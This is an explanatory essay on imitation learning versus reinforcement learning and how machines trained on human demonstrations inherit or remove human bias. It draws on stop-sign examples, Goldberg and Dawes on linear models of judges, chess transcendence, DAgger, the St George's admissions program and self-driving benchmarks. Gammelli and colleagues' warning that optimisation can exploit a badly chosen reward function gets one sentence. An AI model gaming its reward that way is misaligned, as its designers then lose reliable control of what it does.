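# Human Demonstrations, Shaped Rewards and the Inheritance of Human Bias

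## What separates learning from demonstrations from learning from rewards?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning both train a machine to make a series of decisions, as a driver or a robot arm must. In imitation learning, the machine learns from demonstrations, which are records of somebody doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring a higher total. Engineers use both methods because decision rules for such tasks are hard to write by hand. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the two by the form of human feedback, since an expert can either score the machine's behaviour or demonstrate the task.

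The difference between learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards depends largely on the kind of reward and the kind of error involved. People often say, loosely, that a machine trained to copy humans will also copy their errors and prejudices, and that rewards let humans guide a machine without holding it to their own level.

### A car at a stop sign

For a car approaching a stop sign, the *state* is the information available to the controller at a given moment, such as the distance to the line, the speed, and whether another vehicle is in the junction. The *actions* are to brake, coast or accelerate. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). When the car is 20 metres from the line and travelling at 40 km/h, a sensible policy might give braking a probability of 0.95, coasting 0.04 and accelerating 0.01. In most current systems,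 a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

In a demonstration of this task, a person, the *demonstrator*, drives while the state and the action are logged at each step. The log doesn't include the demonstrator's reasons for those actions.

A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions. Suppose the car loses 1 point each second until it clears the junction, when it gains 20. If it crosses the line without stopping, it loses 50 points for that second instead of 1. The learner tries to maximize the *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a car that stops properly and clears the junction on the sixth second has a return of about 7.7, while one that drives straight through and clears it on the third second has a return of −29.8.

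Without the penalty for failing to stop, the second car's return rises to 14.3, and driving through becomes the better policy. The penalty was the learner's only information about what stop signs are for.

### The two objectives

Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as a prediction exercise, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the right answer. Given M recorded pairs of state and action, training looks for the policy that

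maximises (1/M) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

which is to say the policy under which the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that

maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ.

Cloning averages over the states the demonstrators visited, while reinforcement learning averages over the states the learner's own policy leads to.

Suppose the log records 100 drivers arriving at the same state, of whom 80 stopped and 20 drove through. If p is the probability that the policy assigns to stopping, the cloning objective is 0.8 log p + 0.2 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.8. The clone therefore drives through one time in five, because the objective doesn't penalize driving through more than stopping. Regardless of what the drivers did, a reinforcement learner would learn to stop every time with the full reward function, and to drive through every time if the penalty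 were missing.

Learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards differ less in their training steps than in their objectives. Each step of cloning adjusts the parameters to raise log π(a | s) for recorded actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), derives the corresponding step for REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms to train a policy directly on reward. REINFORCE makes the same adjustment for actions the learner took, multiplied by the return of the whole run. The return therefore determines which actions become more likely, rather than the demonstrator's choice, as in cloning.

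The two approaches therefore need different things from people. Cloning needs people who can already do the task and a way to record them, but nobody has to specify the goal. It assumes that the expert acts optimally, as Santana notes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that cloning is generally not designed to outperform the expert, although their survey includes methods that try to.

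Reinforcement learning can work without anyone who is good at the task, but it needs somebody to supply the reward and a setting in which the learner can fail often, since training can take thousands or millions of steps. On physical machines, these attempts use up time, equipment and often human supervision, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that one failure may damage an object or leave the robot stuck. Supplying the reward is also difficult. Gammelli and colleagues warn that optimisation can exploit a badly chosen reward function in ways its designer did not want.

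Inverse reinforcement learning falls between the two. It infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, which an ordinary reinforcement learner can then use. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a move from learning how an expert acts to learning why. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that only copies the expert's actions learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at intersections the expert never visited. An inverse method can infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which carries over to new streets. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that scores everything zero. *Apprenticeship learning* is sometimes used as another name for imitation learning in general, but in its narrow sense it means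 learning a task through such an inferred reward.

### What "shaped reward" means

If the car is rewarded only for clearing the junction, it may wander for a long time early in training with very little to learn from. Shaping adds further rewards along the way. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the shaped reward as R + H, where R is the reward for the task and H is the added term. The phrase "shaped reward" is ambiguous because H can come from very different sources.

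A designer can write the reward. For example, the car might earn half a point for every second it spends slowing down within thirty metres of the stop line. This reward is based on the designer's idea of a good approach to a stop sign, which may be wrong, and not on how people actually drive.

A person can also supply H while watching. For instance, a passenger can press one button for good driving and another for bad, even without knowing how to drive. The feedback the learner receives reflects the passenger's judgement, along with any lapses of attention and any dislike of firm braking.

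In other systems, a program computes H from demonstrations, adding a bonus whenever the learner does what people did in the same state. Cloning uses the same logs, but here the task reward can outweigh them. If most of the logged drivers drove through the sign and a match earns 2 points, the penalty of 50 still makes stopping the better policy. If the designer forgot the penalty but the drivers did stop, a bonus for stopping makes it the better policy again, provided the bonus adds more than 6.6 to the discounted return. If the designer forgot the penalty and the drivers drove through, the bonus adds to the learner's incentive to drive through.

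The human bias that shaped rewards are said to avoid could be a designer's assumptions, a spectator's taste or a demonstrator's habits. Evidence that they avoid one of these is not evidence that they avoid the others.

### How demonstrators fall short

Demonstrations can also have two kinds of fault, which affect training differently. *Noise* consists of errors that vary from one demonstration to the next and tend to cancel out. *Systematic bias* is an error or prejudice that the demonstrations share, so collecting more of them does not remove it.

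Random slips are the clearest case of noise. A driver's foot slides off the brake, or, in an example from *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), someone teaching a robot presses the wrong joystick button. But slips can be hard to distinguish from deliberate movements. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) describes 40 non-experts who each operated a robot gripper to put toppings on ice cream, 34 of them successfully. Many of their seemingly stray movements had a purpose: 14 people shook the jar slightly to test the grip, and 17 poured out a little first to check that the jar was in the right place. A method that discards such movements as noise loses these sensible precautions.

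Limited skill is different because the demonstrator knows what to do but cannot do it well. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) groups limited practice, slow reactions, carelessness and random noise as "execution errors" and models them all as a noise level, from 1% for an expert to 40% for a beginner. Treating them all as noise is convenient, but beginners often repeat the same errors. If a learner driver always brakes late, averaging fifty approaches still gives late braking.

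A skilled demonstrator can still act on false beliefs. For example, a driver used to a lighter car brakes at the point that would have been right for that car. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, argue that many actions which look poor are close to optimal under the person's own mistaken model of how the world responds. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, they inferred people's intentions more accurately by estimating that mistaken model. Blind spots cause similar errors. A driver who cannot see a sign behind a hedge makes a decision that would be reasonable if the sign were not there.

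People can make systematic errors of judgement even when they have the facts right. The driver knows the risk of a collision and still gives too much weight to the three seconds saved. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a footballer who is biased towards whatever is nearby and shoots when passing to a distant teammate would have been better. Such errors overlap with false beliefs, which the same paper lists among the causes of bias. Systematic errors matter in practice because they go in the same direction.

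Objectionable norms differ from the other faults, which make drivers worse at something they were trying to do. A driver could be skilled, well informed and consistent, yet give way to white pedestrians more readily than to black ones. Every trip could end on time and without a collision, and the driver might watch the recording and approve of it. No measure of success at the task would reveal the bias, so somebody has to object to it on other grounds.

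*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) cites an older classification of flaws in demonstrations: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, scenarios too limited to generalise from, and demonstrations of the wrong intention. These categories mostly describe what is wrong with a demonstration, not what caused it. Driving through a stop sign would count as an incorrect action whether the driver's foot slipped, a hedge hid the sign, or the driver believed they didn't have to stop. The cause matters more for the question of inheritance, because it affects whether more demonstrations would dilute the error.

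The bias in a set of demonstrations also depends on who gave them. One driver's wrong idea about the brakes affects all of that driver's logs, but it largely cancels out among a thousand drivers whose ideas are wrong in different directions. Even faultless drivers make a poor training set if they all learned in a town without cyclists. The fault then lies with whoever chose the drivers, and more recordings of the same group would not help. Wu and Lin raise this objection to inverse reinforcement learning, because recordings of people pursuing one specific goal are costly and therefore likely to come from a small group.

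These distinctions were mostly missing from the exchange that gave the question its present form. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised a proposal to teach machines human values through inverse reinforcement learning. They argued that such a learner inherits the biases of its data, as other machine learning does, and may treat injustice as the norm if the people it learns from behave unjustly. Wu and Lin replied in a paper released as a preprint that December and published in conference proceedings in 2018. They held that a shaped reward avoids the problem because the task reward teaches competence. On their account, the human data need not be expert or even concern the task, and only has to show what people in general do and avoid. Their answer assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time. That assumption is acceptable when the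 fault is a slip or clumsy driving, which a good task reward can override, but it gives no protection against a bad norm that most of the demonstrators share.

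## Which of a demonstrator's mistakes does a copy keep?

If most demonstrators share a bad norm, the effect on a clone depends on how the clone turns recorded behaviour into action. The clone at the stop sign matched its drivers' 80/20 split, and the same holds for any number of actions. Let f(a | s) be the share of demonstrators who take action a in state s. With unlimited data, the cloning objective for that state is

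Σ f(a | s) log π(a | s),

which equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f and π, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence is zero only when π equals f. A perfect clone therefore takes every action, right or wrong, as often as the demonstrators do.

Extra recordings improve the estimate of f but don't change f itself. For an action that 40% of drivers take, 100 recordings give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 recordings reduce it to half a point. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a clone that samples its actions from these frequencies earns the average reward of its demonstrators, so it cannot beat the best of them. The proof relies on the assumption that every demonstrator contributes equally in every state.

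### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose drivers at a junction do one of four things, and only stopping at the line is right. In case A, their mistakes are spread across the three wrong actions. In case B, most of the drivers who make a mistake make the same one, perhaps because rolling through is the local custom.

| Action | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the line (right) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
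| Roll through | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stop past the line | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Stop far short of the line | 0.2 | 0 |

A clone that samples from these frequencies errs 60% of the time in both cases. But engineers often lower a trained network's *temperature*, τ, before using it. This setting raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the frequencies stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the probability of the most common action approaches 1.

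| How the clone chooses | Errors in case A | Errors in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at τ = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Samples at τ = 0.5 | 43% | 62% |
| Samples at τ = 0.25 | 16% | 71% |
| Takes the most common action | 0% | 100% |

The same change of setting makes the clone perfect in case A and worse than the drivers it copied in case B. So copying can both remove noise and amplify bias, and more data strengthens both effects. With recordings from 25 case B drivers, stopping at the line would by chance be the most common action in about a quarter of samples. With 1,000 drivers, that would happen in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

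The log also doesn't show which case applies, because the frequencies would be the same if rolling through were the right action in case B. Telling the two situations apart requires information from outside the log, such as a reward or a ranking of the drivers by skill.

### Formulas that imitate expert judges

Psychologists faced this problem decades ago, when they built formulas to imitate professional judgement. The practice, which they called *bootstrapping*, was to fit a formula to an expert's past judgements, without any information about the correct answers, and then replace the expert with the formula.

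*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. Each had rated 861 patients from their scores on the eleven scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the eleven scores. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the actual diagnoses, the typical model's predictions correlated .31, and 86% of the models did better than the psychologist they were fitted to. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and compared it with its psychologist on the rest, the model still did better 72% of the time.

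The gain is small, and an equation from the same research tradition explains why. It splits a judge's accuracy, r, into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows a linear formula of their own, and G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C covers whatever the judge gets right that no linear formula captures. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ was .46 and Rₛ was .77, which makes the first term .24. A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the term rises to .31. The model also loses the second term, which was nearly .05, so the net gain is about .03.

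The psychologists' wrong weights reduced their accuracy far more than their inconsistency did. If they had weighted the eleven scores correctly, G would have been 1 and the models' correlation with the diagnoses would have been .46. Modeling the psychologists therefore raised the correlation by .03 but kept weighting errors that lowered it by .15. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised G only from .68 to .72, which suggests that they shared most of their weighting errors. The averaged ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at .33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about the value of some information, a simulation of them will weight it badly too.

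A 1971 study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon by the psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same kind of improvement. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated .19 with the faculty's later assessments of them as students, while a linear model of the committee reached .25, according to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because changes in the committee's rating scale meant that its own correlation could be calculated for only 23 of the 111 students.

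Dawes's original explanation closely matches the distinction between noise and bias. In that explanation, a decision maker may follow valid principles poorly because of headaches, boredom or the strength of the last few applications. A model extracts the principles, as long as the lapses are not systematically related to the information being considered. But Dawes (1972) withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." An assistant had built 10,000 linear models for each of several prediction tasks. The weights were random except for their direction, which was fixed so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, these random models did about as well as the models of experts, or better.

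In the admissions case, random weights reached .39 and equal weights .48, against .25 for the model of the committee. The committee's relative weighting seems to have made predictions worse, and its model preserved that weighting. This result is consistent with the claim that copying removes noise, since a formula with random weights is also perfectly consistent, but it undermines the idea that a copy distils an expert's wisdom. In these tasks, the useful human contribution was mostly choosing which variables to look at and whether a higher value of each was good or bad.

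Later reviews found the improvement across many more tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. Judges' accuracy averaged .55 and that of their linear models .64, while the best linear formula averaged .79. Again, removing inconsistency closed only part of the gap between the judges and the best formula. The models' advantage was larger when judges were less consistent, had less expertise and had no chance to learn the task. The published version (2008) uses a slightly different collection of 249 settings from 86 papers. Most of the tasks in the working paper came from laboratories, where experimenters usually give the judge a few tidy numbers.

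In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) excluded studies in which judges received feedback and still found that models did better than the judges overall, though worse on some tasks. When ten clinical experts estimated people's intelligence from inkblot tests, the models' correlations fell .14 or more below the experts'. A linear formula discards any skill that depends on combinations of clues. Modern clones need not lose that skill, because a neural network can represent such combinations, but they face the same difficulty with shared misjudgements.

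### Chess programs that beat the players they imitate

Chess shows more clearly what happens when a flexible network imitates many people. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games from the website Lichess whose players were rated no higher than a chosen limit. The networks learned to continue the written record of a game, without ever seeing a board, the rules, or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

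At a temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always selects its most probable move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The researchers use the term *transcendence* for a clone outperforming every demonstrator. At normal temperature the effect disappeared, as their proof predicts. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably for many moves and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most common one, as in case A.

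The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. They measured how varied the moves were in common positions and found less variety in the data with the higher rating limit. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on three networks and on positions that recur often enough to measure, which excludes most of the middle of the game. It also fits case B, because players who have stopped making random blunders are separated from stronger players by something nearly all of them fail to see. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to the removal of errors and claim no evidence that the networks found ideas beyond a human expert.

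Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the same mechanism using simulated experts whose errors they could control. They trained a small language model on sentences the experts wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. But the researchers had deliberately spread out the wrong answers by drawing each expert's false beliefs independently. They note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a majority vote then doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

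Their second mechanism relaxes the assumption that every demonstrator contributes equally in every state, and it needs no majority vote. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each scores 60% on an even mix. If 90% of the recorded answers in each field come from its specialist, a clone that samples from the record will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time, well above either person. If the non-specialist supplies 90% of the answers in each field instead, the clone scores 36%. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for two experts, which is that, on average, the one who answers a question more often must also be the one who answers it better. Copying text from the internet therefore works better on topics that mainly attract knowledgeable people than on topics that attract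 confident amateurs.

### How inconsistent decisions can expose a bias

Noise can also help a learner correct a bias, if the data include outcomes. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2018) makes this argument about résumé screening. A recruiter might wrongly believe that graduates of little-known colleges make poor employees. If the recruiter rejects all of them, the company never learns how any of them would have performed, and an algorithm trained on its records has no evidence against the belief. A less consistent recruiter with the same prejudice lets some through. If 50 out of 1,000 such applicants reach an interview and do as well as everybody else, the records contain evidence that the recruiter was wrong.

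In Cowgill's model, an algorithm can remove a human bias only if the human decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise, it will codify the bias or make it worse. In a field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs, candidates selected by a machine-learning algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those selected by human screeners. Non-traditional candidates, including graduates of non-elite colleges and people without a referral, accounted for much of the gain.

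The argument supports learning from outcomes, though it is sometimes taken as a defence of imitation. A clone of the inconsistent recruiter would reject 95% of applicants from little-known colleges, and at zero temperature it would reject them all. Cowgill's algorithm could do better because it learned from what happened after the screening decision as well as from the decision itself. This corrects the recruiter's bias only as far as the outcome is fair. If the interviewers share the recruiter's prejudice, their verdicts will confirm it.

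### Errors that the copy makes itself

A clone can also fail in ways that no demonstrator did. One cause is that a robot's actions change what it observes next, as Gao and colleagues stress. A cloned driver that steers slightly wrong ends up near the kerb, where a careful human driver never was. The log contains no examples from that position, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car may move further from anything in the data.

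In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bound the extra cost a clone incurs compared with its demonstrator. If the clone errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, a task takes T decisions, and each decision costs at most 1, the extra cost is at most T²ε. In the worst case, the first error takes the clone into unfamiliar states, where every later decision is wrong too. A first error at step t then costs up to T − t + 1, and summing over all the steps gives a total that grows with the square of T.

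With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per decision and runs of T = 100 decisions, a clone whose errors had no effect on later states would average 0.1 errors per run. A clone that got every decision wrong after its first error would average about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 decisions raises these averages to 0.2 and 18.8. Faults in the demonstrations don't cause this *compounding error*. Flawless driving can even make it worse, because a driver who never drifts gives no examples of how to recover.

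With Geoffrey Gordon, Ross and Bagnell proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
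4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

The clone thus learns from its own mistakes as the expert corrects them. If the expert can recover from any single error with little loss, the clone's extra loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². In a kart-racing game, a clone trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, but after 15 rounds DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. The expert must stay available, however, and judge situations without being in control of them. DAgger also leaves the expert's own biases in place, so an expert who believes in rolling through stop signs will recommend it in the new states too.

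Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that the T² bound is often too pessimistic because it treats ε as fixed while T grows. If one network makes every decision, a longer run also supplies more training examples. The network can learn from n × T decisions in n recorded runs, so ε can shrink roughly as 1/(nT), and T²ε then grows only as T/n. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, Foster, Block and Misra prove that the loss is at most proportional to R/n, where R is the largest total reward a run can bring. If R stays fixed as tasks get longer, this bound does not depend on the length of the task.

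Their result requires the logarithmic objective used above and a network that can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. They also show that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for more labels, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this guarantee. The two results are compatible because errors can still compound when data is scarce or the network cannot match the expert. DAgger is most useful when the expert knows how to recover from mistakes but the demonstrations do not show it.

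A clone can also predict the demonstrator's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on and largely ignore the road. It scores well on recorded drives, but on a real road the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a clone that waits for the light doesn't start braking. A clone that cannot see the dashboard drives better, despite having less information, because it has to learn from the pedestrians and the traffic.

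De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the clone's inputs. To fix it, they train a policy that can work with different subsets of the inputs, then find the right subset by trying some out or asking the expert a few questions. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them.

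The reverse problem arises when the demonstrator sees something that the log doesn't record. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls such missing factors hidden confounders when they affect both the action and its result. For instance, holidays raise both airline ticket prices and sales, so a learner trained on airline records without holiday data may infer that higher prices increase sales. A learner that imitates a demonstrator can also mistake this kind of correlation for cause and effect.

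Leaving a factor out of the log can do harm even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on 10% of approaches to a crossing, the driver brakes on exactly those occasions, and the log records only the car's speed and position. A clone that samples its actions at the rates in the log will brake at random on 10% of approaches and do the wrong thing on 18% of all approaches. A clone that always takes the most common action will never brake, so it will be wrong on only 10% of approaches, but a pedestrian will be in the road on every one of those.

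## Where have machines been found repeating human flaws?

A model trained to imitate people can repeat a flaw from their demonstrations or develop one of its own, and the two can look the same. Telling them apart requires comparing the model with the people it copied, and several of the best-known cases lack that comparison.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received more than 2,000 applications a year and rejected about three quarters of them on the written form alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wrote a program to do this first screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and tried to reproduce their method. He mainly wanted to save time but also hoped to remove the selectors' inconsistencies.

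*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was making all the initial selections. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average.

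Two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Each year, as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

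Franglen compared his program's output with human decisions and changed the program until the two matched. Cloning follows the same procedure, though Franglen wrote his rules by hand and a modern clone learns them from data. His program was similar to the formulas that Goldberg fitted to clinical psychologists' judgments, but it was used to decide people's careers.

Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". They cite its close match with the panel, but that match doesn't rule out new bias. If the program and the panel agreed on 95% of the 2,000 applicants, they disagreed on about 100 a year, so the program alone could have caused all 60 refusals. The origin of the rules is better evidence. When colleagues on an internal review questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that he had derived those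 rules from data on earlier admissions. If he was right, the panel had been favouring applicants with European names for years, though not necessarily by 15 points each.

Automation made this systematic bias more uniform. A human selector might overlook a surname or be in a generous mood, but the program applied its deduction every time. That regularity also made the bias easier to prove. Discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had written its prejudices into a program that investigators could inspect. The school had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

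Those numbers also helped to hide the problem. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that some 37% of St George's non-white entrants came through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of its white entrants. The student body therefore looked mixed while the program was turning qualified people away. The clearing figures are also a rough check on the selectors' judgement, of the kind Cowgill looked for in hiring records. They suggest that the first sift had undervalued applicants who went on to get the grades.

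### Red lights in the driving logs

Self-driving cars are a more direct test, because their makers train them on recordings of human drivers. A car's *planner* chooses the path it will follow over the next few seconds. Many researchers compare planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in cities. It simulates each proposed path and scores it for safety, progress and comfort.

Some of the recorded drivers broke the law. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, show a driver in Singapore travelling the wrong way in the opposite lane and another in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. They collected the test scenes in which the human drivers scored below 80 out of 100 on the benchmark's second version. In those scenes the drivers averaged 70.4 for obeying traffic lights and 46.2 for keeping to their lane. Their overall average was 50.0, compared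 with 90.3 across the full test set.

What counts as bad driving depends on the scoring rules. The benchmark's first version did not score traffic lights or driving direction. Lian and colleagues selected the scenes where humans scored badly under that version. The drivers in those scenes had near-perfect safety scores and lost most of their points for slow progress, where they scored 60.1 compared with 87.4 in the full test set, so some of them may just have been cautious.

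Lian and colleagues warn that bad examples "may misguide" a planner trained by imitation, but they don't test whether this happens. Their system, PaIR-Drive, starts from a given path and uses a second network, trained by reward in a simulator, to propose changes such as moving left or slowing down. When they gave it the human drivers' paths in the low-scoring scenes, the traffic-light score rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and the overall score from 50.0 to 60.8, while both comfort scores fell, one only slightly. Training by reward can therefore correct some recorded violations, although the traffic-light score remained poor. To test for inheritance, researchers would need to train one planner on all the logs and another on the logs without the violations, then count the red lights each ran.

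Lian and colleagues list scores out of 100, from the benchmark's first version, for planners trained only by imitation. These scores suggest that most of the planners' faults come from something other than human flaws.

| Driver | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on the drivable surface | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.7 |
| DiffusionDrive (imitation) | 98.2 | 96.2 | 88.1 |
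| Transfuser (imitation) | 97.7 | 92.8 | 84.0 |

The human drivers never hit anything or left the road in these scenes, but the clones sometimes did both. The humans may have scored perfectly because the benchmark's designers left out scenes in which the drivers failed, so the comparison doesn't rule out every kind of inheritance. Still, the planners lose most of their points on things the drivers in the test did correctly.

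On the second version of the benchmark, which does score traffic lights, the imitation planners get 99.8 or 99.9 for obeying them. But the scoring formula includes a filter for items on which the human driver scored zero, so a planner that repeats a recorded violation may not lose points for it. The high scores therefore don't prove that the planners avoid copying the drivers in the logs who ran red lights, and the benchmark is a poor test for inherited violations.

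Driving logs can also mislead a planner even when they contain no errors. Lian and colleagues note that 73.9% of the scenes in nuScenes, another widely used driving dataset, show a car going straight. A planner trained on it has comparatively few examples of anything else to learn from. Every log from the same kind of route shares this flaw, but it comes from the choice of recordings, not from the drivers.

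### When the objective cannot see danger

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests why planners trained to imitate competent drivers crash. Many planners learn by minimising the distance between their proposed path and the one the human took. This objective penalises deviations of the same size equally, whatever their consequences.

Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the human driver stops two metres behind it. A plan that stops three metres further forward hits the car, while one that stops three metres further back is harmless. If training penalises the squared distance from the human's stopping point, both plans have an error of 9. A plan that stops four metres further back is also harmless but has an error of 16, so training penalises it more than the collision. The same can happen with sideways errors. When a car overtakes in a narrow gap, a path that differs from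 the human's by less than a metre may leave the lane or clip another vehicle, but its penalty will be small.

Data from more careful drivers would not fix this, because the problem is how the planner's similarity to the driver is measured. A log records where the driver went but not how much room there was on either side. The planner will make some errors however good its data is, and an objective based only on distance from the driver's path penalizes a dangerous error no more than a safe one of the same size.

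Shang and colleagues' remedy brings in a second source of information. Their planner chooses from a fixed list of possible paths. For each path a, they calculate its similarity to the human's path, Sim(a), and its score in the simulator, PDMS(a). They then train the planner to give each path a probability proportional to

Sim(a)^w₁ × PDMS(a)^w₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. The simulator's score is itself a product that includes a term for collisions and another for staying on the road. A path that causes a crash scores close to zero, and its target probability falls with it, even if the path is almost identical to the human's.

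In a second stage, the planner compares pairs of paths. The preferred path has the highest combined score. The rejected path is unsafe but close to the human's path or, in another version of the method, to the preferred path. Training raises the probability of the preferred path relative to the rejected one, and so focuses on the cases that imitation handles worst.

The finished planner scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 88.1 for the best planner trained by imitation alone and 94.8 for the human drivers. The improvement supports the diagnosis, though the simulator also gave the planner information that the imitation planners lacked. The score does not guard against the violations in the logs, because this version leaves out traffic lights. A human driver or planner that ran a red light without a near miss would still get full marks.

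### Tesla's human examples

Tesla has applied imitation on a far larger scale. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), originally relied on rules engineers wrote for particular situations. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, which summarises a preview of Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, reports that version 12 instead uses a neural network that plans the car's path after training on video of human drivers. By the beginning of 2023 the network had analysed 10 million video clips. An engineer demonstrated its advantages on a course with rubbish bins, debris and fallen traffic cones, where it could steer around obstacles even if that meant breaking a rule.

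Tesla trained on a selection of its customers' driving. Musk told the employees who reviewed the footage to train the system on what "a five-star Uber driver would do." This kind of selection removes clumsy or reckless driving, as long as the reviewers recognise it, but it does less about habits they share. Suppose half the clips at a stop sign show a car rolling through slowly, and the reviewers reject one in ten of those but none of the full stops. The share of rolling stops falls only from 50% to 47%. The five-star standard might not exclude rolling stops anyway, since a passenger in a hurry may not mind them.

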